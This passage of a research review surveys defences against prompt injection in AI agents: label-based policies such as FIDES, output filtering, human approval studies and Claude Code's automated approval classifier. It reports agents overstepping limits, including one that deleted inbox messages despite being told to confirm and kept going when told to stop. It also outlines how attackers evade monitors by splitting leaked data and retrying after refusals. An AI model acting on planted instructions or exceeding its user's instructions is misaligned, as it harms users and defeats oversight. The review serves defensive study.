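- An action with consequences may run only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to take it. A stricter version also requires trusted arguments.
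- A tool may send data *d* to a set of recipients *R* only if *R* ⊆ readers(*d*), so that every recipient has permission to read it.

The second rule stops the agent from sending data to people who aren't allowed to see it, but an injection can still influence the agent.

Some tasks require the agent to react to what it reads. For example, a user might ask it to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting it finds to the calendar. FIDES can restrict the second model to answering yes or no, and show that answer to the planning model. An attacker can fake a meeting request, but a yes or no answer can't contain further instructions. A policy can therefore allow the calendar entry even though the answer came from untrusted mail.

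Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, without this yes-or-no feature. An ordinary agent fell for 152 attacks. FIDES fell for 21 when it only hid data, about as many as AgentDojo's tool filter (20), and for none when it also enforced the rules. These are the shares of tasks completed when nobody attacked:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Bank | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
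| Ordinary agent with the rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with the rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Completion, weighted by the number of tasks in each setting, fell from about 82% for the ordinary agent to 52% for FIDES. It fell most in the bank and Slack settings, where the right next step in more than 40% of tasks depends on data the agent has to read, such as a file of payment instructions. Some other failures came from GPT-4o confusing the variable names, and a better model makes fewer of these mistakes. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

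### What the guarantee covers

Progent's argument rules, CaMeL and FIDES all guarantee that a tool call that breaks the policy will not run, provided that the policy and any labels are right and the enforcing software works. The guarantee holds whatever the model outputs and however an attacker words the planted text.

Even with this guarantee, the policy may allow some harmful actions. AgentDojo counted three successful attacks against FIDES with the policy enforced. Costa and colleagues inspected such cases and discounted them. In some, the software had blocked the call but AgentDojo counted the attempt. In others, the policy allowed the action, such as a Slack message with no web address, or the attack had only altered some text. It is fair to conclude that no attack broke the policy, but a user might still object to a Slack message that an attacker wrote.

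The labels in this test were also better than most deployers could produce. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A real deployer doesn't have a list of future attacks, so they may label too little data as untrusted and let some attacks through, or label too much and block more legitimate work.

FIDES and CaMeL also rely on the user's request and the tool descriptions being trustworthy. Li and colleagues tested CaMeL on MCPTox, a benchmark that hides instructions in tool descriptions, and 12.3% of the attacks on Qwen3-max succeeded. The guarantee also does not make the answer accurate, since text in an email can still cause the second model to return an empty summary. FIDES controls where data goes but not what someone can infer from the agent's behaviour. If the agent contacts a clinic only when a private file mentions an illness,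 the contact itself reveals that the file mentions one.

### How many approvals the labels save

Most comparisons are between a restricted agent that never asks for help and an unrestricted agent that can take any action without approval. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that this is unfair, because cautious deployers already make the unrestricted agent ask a person before each consequential action. Labels can remove many of those requests, since a call that satisfies the policy needs no security approval.

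They therefore count the approvals an agent needs across all the tasks it completes, and the share of tasks it completes without any. They also built Prudentia, an agent based on FIDES that is given the policies and must justify opening a variable before doing so. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action that follows. If a trusted colleague emails a list of ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once and avoid ten separate requests.

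These are the AgentDojo results with GPT-5:

| Agent | Tasks completed | Approvals needed | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 72.3% | 52.0 | 35.1% |
| The same agent with labels and policies | 72.3% | 40.4 | 43.4% |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 41.3 | 57.1% |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 7.3 | 72.7% |

With GPT-5, Prudentia needed 86% fewer approvals than the agent that always asks, and it completed more tasks. With GPT-4o, it cut approvals from 59.4 to 23.8, but task completion fell from 72.2% to 61.4%. The effect on task completion therefore depends heavily on whether the model can plan around the restrictions. Prudentia also uses more computing. With GPT-4o, its average cost per task was 3.9 to 6.3 cents, depending on the setting, compared with 0.4 to 1.1 cents for the simple agent with labels.

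On WASP, a benchmark for browser agents, planted text diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and website. It never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. But WASP has only two user tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post, and neither requires the agent to read what strangers have written.

These tests involved no human participants, and Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would approve every harmless request and catch every attack. Endorsement depends especially on that assumption, because endorsing an email that contains a hidden instruction lets it influence every later step, while wrongly approving a payment loses only that payment. The labels also can't replace approvals that guard against the model's own mistakes, because an agent can misread an honest request without breaking any rule about data.

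### Filtering what leaves the system

Output filtering checks text as it leaves the model and doesn't need a plan or labels on every value. The right check depends on where the text is going.

If a program shows the text to a user, it can display links as plain text and refuse to load remote images. Reddy and Gujral judge that a strict content security policy, which limits the addresses a web page may contact, would have blocked the image request in EchoLeak. They also recommend removing extra parameters from links to approved sites, since these parameters can carry stolen data. Their assessment covers one known attack and does not measure a success rate.

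A program that receives text from an agent can validate it before using it. For example, if an agent has to save a report in a project folder, a check on the file path can reject any location the model chooses outside that folder. *ToFu* (2026) describes checks of this kind for web addresses, file paths and commands. One rejects web addresses that lead into a private network, and another rejects command arguments containing characters that a shell would treat as instructions. *ToFu* also describes an agent component that runs each call immediately, without any check.

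A deployer can restrict where an agent sends web requests. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that automatically previews web pages. The user asked for a summary of a page, and the attacker had planted instructions in places such as its title and description. The agent sent private data to the attacker in about 89% of 480 runs. Checks on the agent's answer missed 95% of the successful attacks, because the data had left in a separate web request and the answer looked normal.

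Simple scanners that check requests for sensitive data also missed the leak when the attacker split the data across several requests, which cut the amount leaked in any single request by 73%. Lan and colleagues found that a list of approved sites and checks on redirects worked considerably better than defences in the prompt. A list of approved sites blocks requests by their destination, so splitting up the data makes no difference. But the experiment used one small model, Qwen2.5 7B, with the private data already in its prompt, so the 89% is weak evidence about current products.

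Measurements of how much output filtering alone reduces successful attacks are hard to find. AgentDojo can't easily provide them, because it scores changes in simulated accounts and has no screen that might load an image. The case for blocking remote images therefore rests on how the known leaks worked. That is strong evidence for blocking this one route, but it doesn't show what share of all attacks would use it.

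Filters that look for suspicious text can miss many attacks. PromptArmor uses a language model to clean outside text before the agent reads it. In Li and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-max, it cut the attack success rate from 21.2% to 0.8% on AgentDojo, but only from 76.3% to 60.3% on AgentLAB, where the attacker had refined the planted text and spread it over several records. Shi and colleagues found that three trained detectors missed many AgentDojo attacks and also raised many false alarms.

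An attacker can't weaken a fixed rule by rewriting the message, but can look for something the rule allows, such as the approved Microsoft service in EchoLeak.

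## Studies of people approving agents' actions

When rules and labels can't determine whether an action is safe, many deployments leave the decision to a person. The best results for Progent and Prudentia assumed an approver who catches every attack, but real approvers miss many.

A confirmation step stops a harmful action only if the agent asks first and the person then refuses. So the share of harmful actions it stops is

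share stopped = P(agent asks) × P(person refuses, once asked)

In tests without an attacker, the first factor is now close to 100% for payments and other serious actions. The second has ranged from about 5% to 76%, depending on how many requests people have already seen, how often the requests are bad and what the approval prompt shows.

### Whether the agent asks

OpenAI trains its agents to ask before they change anything in the outside world, for example by buying something or sending an email. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that in tests before its release in July 2025, ChatGPT agent asked in 91.0% of the cases in which it should have. OpenAI calls this an underestimate, because many of the recorded failures were errors in the test. Among critical actions, the rate was 100.0% for payments and for changes to who can open a document, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages.

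Those models had learned one fixed policy on when to ask. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a more flexible arrangement, in which the model follows OpenAI's policy for high-risk actions and a second policy that each developer can write into the prompt. OpenAI replaced the test at the same time, so the 2025 scores can't be compared with later ones. OpenAI gives these scores on the new test in its system card for GPT-5.6, where 1.00 is perfect:

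| Action | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial transaction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| High-stakes message | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Other actions that need confirmation | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

The scores have barely changed across four models, and differences of one or two hundredths may be noise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised transactions in realistic browsing and office tests. That could be because it asks for approval more often or attempts fewer such transactions.

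A high score doesn't rule out needless questions, since an agent that asked before every click would never miss a necessary one. More importantly for prompt injection, OpenAI's 2025 card presents these scores as evidence about the agent's own mistakes, although it also lists confirmations as a protection against attacks. The model in these products decides when to ask, so if planted text can make it send an email, the text may also be able to make it skip the question.

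Telling an agent to ask before acting is not a reliable safeguard, even when there is no attacker. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. Building the approval step into the tool, as OWASP advises, avoids this problem.

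Whether an agent asks the user before acting also depends on who built it. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested six browser agents on 16 tasks involving "dark patterns", page designs such as pre-ticked consent boxes that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make. OpenAI's Operator paused to ask the user in five of the tasks, and Anthropic's computer-use agent did so in four. The other four agents, which combined a general-purpose model with separate browser-control software, never did. All six are now old, but a deployer who assembles an agent from parts still can't assume that it will ask when a finished product would.

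### How often people refuse a bad request

Anthropic measured the second factor in an experiment published in August 2026, when it made automated approval the default for many Claude Code users. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

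Of about 1,050 testers, only 143 (13.6%) refused, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits approval fatigue. Part of the fall could come from differences between testers, since people who click quickly see more prompts, and Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to plant the command. Fatigue is also only a small part of the problem, because about five in six testers approved the command even early in a session. If testers had kept refusing at the early rate, the overall refusal rate would have risen only from 13.6% to about 17%.

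The setting may have made the testers careless, since they were not working on their own projects and had no files or money to lose. But they knew they were in a study, which tends to make people more careful, and a command from a real attack might look more like part of the job. Anthropic chose the commands, describes them only as "clearly dangerous", and was using the result to promote its alternative. These are good reasons to doubt the exact figure. Still, if developers at work refused 90% of such commands, the setting would have to account for a more than sixfold difference, which seems unlikely.

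The earlier example of two email assistants assumed that a user would send one in ten malicious drafts unread. If users instead let through 86.4% of them, as Anthropic's testers did with the commands, the draft-only assistant's yearly loss rises from $1,900 to about $14,100, while the full-access assistant still loses $52,300. Of the roughly $38,200 difference, $36,000 comes from the draft-only assistant's lack of access to files and payments, and only about $2,200 comes from the user's review.

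The planted command is better evidence than the everyday figures from Claude Code, whose users approve 97% of single actions and reject 39% of plans. Most everyday requests are probably safe, and users may reject a plan just because it is a poor way to do the job.

People refused bad requests much more often in two smaller studies. Yan asked people with no software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day, in which some of its actions went beyond the job. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked volunteers to review requests from agents, half of which broke the user's instructions. These are the results for the simplest design in each study, in which people decided on every request:

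| Study | Bad requests each person saw | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1, in a session that could pass 50 prompts | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Yan | 7 of 18 | 60% |

The participants and requests differed between studies, so the table can't show why the results differed. A likely cause is that participants in the two smaller studies had only to review requests, and bad requests were common enough that refusing one gave them a reason to read the next. Anthropic's set-up is closer to ordinary use in both respects, because attacks on a real agent are rare and the user is usually trying to get something else done.

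### What the prompt shows

Some bad requests look harmless even to a careful reader. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Planted text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user allows the tool and the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, but the approval prompt doesn't show that the agent put the raw rows in the file several steps earlier.

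Hossain and colleagues tested four prompt designs on 80 volunteers, with 20 people per design. The first three designs show progressively more information, and the fourth rearranges the facts in the third.

| What the prompt shows | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool, file and recipient as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
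| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

For the auditor's report, the summary states that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The summary doesn't flag this as a violation of the user's original instruction to send only the totals. That instruction appears on the same screen, and the approver has to compare it with the summary.

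Most of the improvement came from showing more information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the plain prompt and the full log, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. They were a further 8.3 points lower with the summary, or 7.9 after adjusting for differences such as task type and request order. But the 95% interval for the adjusted figure runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so the summary may not have prevented any unsafe approvals. It did seem to save about five seconds per decision compared with the log.

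Fuller prompts also have drawbacks. With the summary, people took twice as long as with the plain prompt, rated the work as much more demanding, and refused 14.2% of safe requests instead of 8.3%. At 33 seconds each, 100 requests a day would take 55 minutes. Few users would put up with that, so a deployer who wants people to read fuller prompts has to send fewer of them.

The summary did not help with violations that depended on a chain of steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the summary. A one-sentence summary may be too short to explain how data passed through several files, though the numbers are small.

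A hijacked agent could summarize its own actions falsely, so Hossain and colleagues built a separate monitor that records every tool call and tracks which data went into which file, much as FIDES tracks labels. In a separate test, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations. When it misses one, the approver sees a reassuring summary that omits the violation. Hossain and colleagues have not yet tested whether people notice a wrong summary. They cite earlier research in which an interface that helped people find agents' errors faster also gave them false confidence.

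The volunteers were unpaid, and the researchers did not register their analysis in advance. A bigger limitation is that half of the requests were unsafe. The study shows what people can do with better information when they are watching for unsafe requests, but someone who expects every request to be safe may not read the summary either.

### Watching an agent work

Another approach is to have the user watch the agent instead of approving each action. When ChatGPT agent launched, it had a "Watch Mode" that turned on whenever the agent was working somewhere sensitive, such as an email or bank account. The agent stopped if the user became inactive or left the conversation. This kept the user present but could not ensure that they noticed what the agent was doing.

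Tang and colleagues studied a similar arrangement with 22 people. Each person did eight of the dark-pattern tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight by watching a recording. They could pause the recording, skip the task to reject the agent's actions, or let it play to approve them. Supervisors avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone in ten tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. The paper's text gives the number of improvements as 14, which seems to include the four ties.

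Operator may deserve much of the credit. When the researchers tested it without a supervisor, it avoided the manipulation in 11 tasks and paused to ask in the other five. Those five were also the tasks in which the supervisors did worst:

| Manipulation | Avoided it when working alone | Avoided it when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Trick question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Settings ticked in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
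| Forced disclosure of personal data | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Hidden information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Forced registration | 40.0% | 25.0% |

In the last three, at least half of the supervisors let the agent do what the page's designer wanted. Each percentage comes from only about 11 people, so the exact figures are unreliable. Still, stopping the agent at the right moment does little to reduce the risk if the person then approves the action. Several people accepted forced registration because they were used to websites that require an account.

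Supervising also narrowed people's attention. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases when supervising, compared with 59% when working alone. Some looked only at the product the agent had picked. Thirteen of the 22 participants said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice, because the screen showed its actions but not its reasons. The pages in this study manipulated people through their design and contained no planted instructions, so the results bear only indirectly on prompt injection. But a supervisor who looks at only part of a page could also miss an attack that works through a plausible-looking page.

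### Fewer prompts, and rules written in advance

If people approve too much because they see too many prompts, one remedy is to show them fewer. Yan compared two ways of doing this with the usual practice of asking about every action. The 113 participants supervised an agent through 18 actions involving email, a trip to the airport and other errands. The user's instructions required 11 of the actions. The other seven went beyond the instructions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. The agent overreached in these cases on its own, without an attacker.

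One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the actions that a model passed on to them. A third group first wrote a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Outcome | Every action | Model chooses what to pass on | Rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
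| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Overreach blocked in total | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than asking about every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the model-based design, but that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

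The rules settled so little mainly because 114 of the 140 were "ask" rules, which postpone the decision until the agent tries to act. But this doesn't explain why the rules did worse than asking every time, since people could still refuse when prompted. Of the 245 overreach actions in this group, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 produced a prompt, and people approved 133 of them (67%). If they had approved only 40.3%, like the people who saw every action, rules and refusals together would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than asking every time.

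So the gap arose when people answered the prompts, but Yan's study can't show why. Cautious people may have written "never" and so seen fewer prompts, leaving the less cautious to answer the rest. That could explain at most part of the difference in this sample. Even if every action that never reached a prompt counts as a refusal, people in the rules group approved 133 of 245 actions (54%), still well above 40.3%. Writing rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the danger, but nobody has tested this.

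The middle column of the table shows that people were no more careful with ten prompts than with 18. The model allowed eight harmless actions itself and passed the other ten to people, including all seven that were overreach. People still approved 46.1% of the overreach. The session lasted only about 11 minutes, so fatigue had little time to build up, and fewer prompts might help more over a full working day.

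Approving overreach is sometimes reasonable. In the group that saw every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, but only 21% let it announce the user's trip publicly. Yan's figures therefore measure how often people let an agent exceed its instructions, and overstate how often they accept real harm. The day was also simulated, so participants' own money and messages were not at risk. Yan put some later participants in the rules group without randomising them, but the result was similar among the first 94, whom the software had assigned at random.

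None of the required actions involved reading private data, so setting the private-data rule to "never" would have blocked all overreach of this kind without blocking any required action. Only 10 of the 35 people who wrote rules chose "never", while 23 chose "ask" and two chose "allow". They could not know in advance what the day would require, and "ask" must have looked like a safe compromise. A deployer who knows that the job doesn't require private data can leave out that access. Deployers can't detect the problem from users' impressions, since people in all three groups reported a high sense of control.

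### Which decisions to leave to a person

These results favour taking most decisions away from the approver, and software can settle many of them before anyone sees a prompt. When Hossain and colleagues used their monitor as an automatic gate, harmful actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs of one small model. The agent completed 100 of 120 legitimate runs, down from 104. The gate blocked actions when the monitor lacked the evidence to judge them. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending those cases to a person instead, with a note of what is missing, which would leave the approver with only the few requests where human judgment helps.

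The timing of a check matters as well. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat it as a trade-off in the user's time. Every check takes a few seconds, but a long gap between checks means more steps to search and repeat if something has gone wrong. If each step has a 95% chance of being right, a task of 30 steps has only a 21% chance of containing no error:

0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21

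One method estimates how likely each step of a task is to fail and places checks where they should save the most time. In a test with 48 people, tasks took 13.54% less time with checks along the way than with one check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the intermediate checks.

The agents in that test made ordinary mistakes, which the user could find and have the agent redo. An attack may do something irreversible. If an agent emails a customer list to a stranger at step 12, a check at step 15 comes too late, even if that timing suits the average task. For security, the confirmation prompt has to come just before an action that sends something out, spends money or destroys data. Checks placed to save time can also be useful, but they don't replace a check before such actions.

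Applied to the assistants in the earlier examples, these findings suggest the following division of work:

| Request | Who should decide | What an approver would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| List the files in a project folder | Software allows it | – |
| Read bank records for a task that doesn't need them | Software refuses it | – |
| Pay a known supplier a normal amount | Software allows it, within a limit | – |
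| Pay a new account | A person, just before payment | The amount, the account and which message the account number came from |
| Send an internal file to an outsider | A person, if labels can't settle it | The recipient, what the file contains and any limit the user set |
| Start a long task | A person, before the agent reads outside text | The planned steps, tools and recipients |

The last row relies on evidence that people push back on plans, which only weakly suggests that they would catch a dangerous one. Approving a plan takes only one decision, but it gives little protection unless software then stops the agent from deviating from it.

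The study by Hossain and colleagues supports showing the person who reviews a request the exact action, the limits the user set, and the earlier steps that bear on it. These details should come from software that records what the agent did, because the agent's own description may be part of the attack. A summary of the consequences is worth adding if it links to the evidence and shows where evidence is missing, although its benefit is uncertain. The approval should cover only the action on the screen, so the software should ask again if the recipient or file changes afterwards.

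None of the studies measured how well a good confirmation prompt works when attacks are rare and the approver is busy. As a rough guide, suppose an agent asks before making 98% of harmful payments. If people refuse 13.6% of those requests, as in Anthropic's experiment, the confirmation step stops about 13% of harmful payments. If they refuse 75.8%, as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did with the fullest prompt, it stops about 74%. Making the agent ask every time would add less than two percentage points in either case, so the approver's attention matters far more than getting the agent to ask about the remaining 2%.

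A deployer can measure where their own approvers fall in that range by using Anthropic's method of occasionally inserting a request that looks dangerous but cannot run. Fifty such tests would estimate the refusal rate to within about 14 percentage points, enough to distinguish a confirmation step that usually works from one that usually fails.

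## Developers' attack tests and automated approval

Some developers now have a second model approve or reject an agent's requests, because people approve so many bad ones. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer automated approval in their coding agents, and a few attack tests have run the same model with and without it. These tests can show how much automated approval adds to the model's own resistance, but most of the figures come from companies that sell the products.

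### How automated approval works in Claude Code

Anthropic calls its version auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes checks on both what the agent reads and what it tries to do:

1. A tool returns a web page, a file or some other result, and a detector scans it for planted instructions. If the text looks suspicious, the detector adds a warning to the prompt, but the model still receives the text.
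2. The model requests a tool call. Fixed rules immediately allow the safest calls, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project, where the user can review the changes later.
3. Any other call, such as a shell command or a web request, goes to a classifier. This is a language model with more than twenty default rules on what to block, including destroying data and sending it to outsiders. It first gives a yes-or-no verdict, with instructions to block if in doubt.
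4. If the first verdict is to block, the classifier considers the call again, this time reasoning step by step.
5. If it still decides to block, the agent receives the refusal with a reason and can look for a safer way to do the job. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the tool results because planted text arrives in them, and the agent's own explanations because they might lead the classifier to allow a bad action. If planted text causes an agent to try to send a project's passwords to an outside website, the tool call still shows that the agent is trying to send passwords to a site the user never mentioned, which is enough for the classifier to block it.

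However, the classifier can't determine where a value came from. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in an email, planted text might supply the attacker's account number. The classifier then receives a request to pay a bill and a payment to some account, just as it would if the account were the right one. Systems that track the origin of data, such as FIDES, keep the information needed to flag that payment.

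Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest bad actions but blocked actions the user had clearly requested.

When one agent hands part of a job to another, the second agent treats the instruction as if the user had written it, so the classifier checks the instruction before it goes out. The classifier also reviews the second agent's actions when the results come back, in case planted text hijacked that agent, but by then it can only add a warning.

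### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic measured two kinds of error in March 2026, blocking harmless actions and missing dangerous ones:

| Error | First verdict alone | Both verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked an ordinary action (10,000 by Anthropic staff) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed a real action that overreached (52 cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed an artificial attempt to leak data (1,000 cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

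The second verdict makes the system much less disruptive to use. In 250 ordinary actions, the first verdict alone would wrongly block about 21, and the two together about one. But adding the second verdict also lets through roughly three times as many dangerous actions. Someone building a similar check for an agent that makes a few large payments might reasonably prefer the first verdict alone.

The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed code changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. These cases came from agents working on what the user had asked for. An injected action unrelated to the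 user's request may be easier to catch, which could partly explain the lower miss rate for data leaks.

A refusal also doesn't end the session, so a hijacked agent may try again. If it tried to leak data three times, and each attempt had an independent 5.7% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success would be about 16%.

False alarms matter less when the agent can deal with them itself. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes an earlier design for a browser agent, in which a monitor paused the work whenever it detected a possible injection. The monitor caught 76 of 77 test attacks and flagged 46 of 13,704 ordinary screens, or about 0.3%. At that rate, if one screen in 10,000 contained an attack, the user would face about 34 false alarms for every real one. In Claude Code, the agent can usually get past a false alarm with one more attempt.

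By August 2026, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had planted in its study of human testers, who refused 13.6%. In Anthropic's command-by-command comparison, the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. Requiring both to approve would therefore have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), barely more than the classifier alone, and would bring back all the approval prompts. An approver more careful than these testers would stop more of the commands that the classifier misses.

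Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. In response, Anthropic improved the classifier by giving it more information, such as whether code was being sent to a public or private destination. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These rates can't be compared with the 17% from March, because the actions were different.

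Evidence from everyday use is weaker. In May and June 2026, Anthropic used a model to grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those doing the riskiest work may have kept manual approval. The auto mode rate would also look lower, without any reduction in harm, if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in that mode.

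In March, Anthropic said that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action. In August, it still recommended that users themselves review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Attacks on the same model under different settings

Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to compare Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex in July 2026. The test had 72 scenarios with planted instructions, and each model faced every scenario ten times. A successful attack would have done something irreversible outside the test, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud. Anthropic published these success rates:

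| Agent | Full access, no approvals | Automated approval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the change of setting cut successful attacks by more than two-thirds, from 137 to 42 in 720 attempts. The two modes of Codex may differ in more than the automated reviewer, so the reviewer may not account for the whole reduction.

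The Claude result is much weaker evidence about automated approval. Anthropic tested Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 with auto mode. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successful attacks in 2,160 attempts, and a fall from two to zero could easily be chance. The models themselves resisted nearly all of these attacks, which left auto mode almost nothing to stop.

Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it paid for the test and used the results to promote auto mode. It had not seen the scenarios beforehand, so it is less likely to have trained its models to pass them. The attackers had tuned their attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that does not appear in the results. This could have hurt the newer Claude models if they shared its weaknesses, or helped them if Anthropic had since fixed those weaknesses. The test did not include the new version of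 OpenAI's reviewer, which OpenAI released shortly before Anthropic published the results.

Both agents also used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs that lacked the protections in the companies' own browser extensions. Anthropic notes that OpenAI's models did worse on tasks that required working from screenshots. The 19.03% is therefore not the rate to expect in OpenAI's own browser product.

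Even with no successes in 720 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as 0.4% if the attempts were independent. But ten attempts at the same scenario are not independent. Counting only the 72 scenarios, up to about 4% of similar scenarios could be vulnerable. Willison wrote cautiously that he "would love to believe" Anthropic had solved the problem. Attackers who adapt succeed more often than fixed tests suggest, and three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) described a researcher's report of an attack that usually got past auto mode.

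Better evidence for the setting itself comes from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the report on safety tests that accompanied the model. Professional attackers had ten attempts in each of 129 browser scenarios. These are the results for models that reasoned before acting:

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Attempts that succeeded, auto mode | Scenarios broken, auto mode |
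|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

In this test, the models were vulnerable enough for auto mode to make a visible difference. Attackers succeeded about 406 times against Opus 4.8 without auto mode and once with it. Opus 4.8 with auto mode also did far better than the newer Opus 5 without it. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* credits Opus 5 with allowing no successful attacks, but the model needed auto mode to achieve that result.

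A user who switches on auto mode would gain less than these figures suggest. The test used Claude Cowork, which always runs the detector for planted instructions, so no user has the unprotected version. Anthropic tested the detector alone in two settings, but not in the browser. In coding tests, the detector cut successful attempts against Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09%. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, the rate fell only from 7.14% to 5.11%. If the detector performs similarly in the browser, the classifier must have stopped many of the remaining attacks.

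### Why results from different environments are hard to compare

Results from different environments can make one kind of access look much more dangerous than another. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, never succeeded in a coding environment, even with 200 attempts at each goal. In a graphical environment, where the model worked by looking at the screen, Shade achieved 78.6% of its goals within 200 attempts.

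The two environments gave the model different powers, but they also used different attackers. An earlier model had stopped every attack in the original graphical test, so Anthropic and Gray Swan replaced the attacker with a stronger one. The card reports results for both attackers against Opus 4.6, with extended reasoning and no added safeguards:

| Environment | Success on one attempt | Success within 200 attempts |
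|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0% | 0% |
| Graphical, original attacker | 0% | 0% |
| Graphical, stronger attacker | 17.8% | 78.6% |

The original attacker produced no difference between the environments, so the contrast reflects the attacker more than the danger of letting a model use a screen. Added safeguards reduced the 78.6% to 57.1%, so they were far from sufficient against the stronger attacker.

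The graphical scenarios differed in other ways too. They were simplified, and the model could always find the planted text, so Anthropic expects lower rates in real use. The percentages are also consistent with a test of only 14 scenarios, the number Anthropic used in July; 78.6% would then be 11 of the 14. Alhindi's experiment avoided such differences by changing only the permissions.

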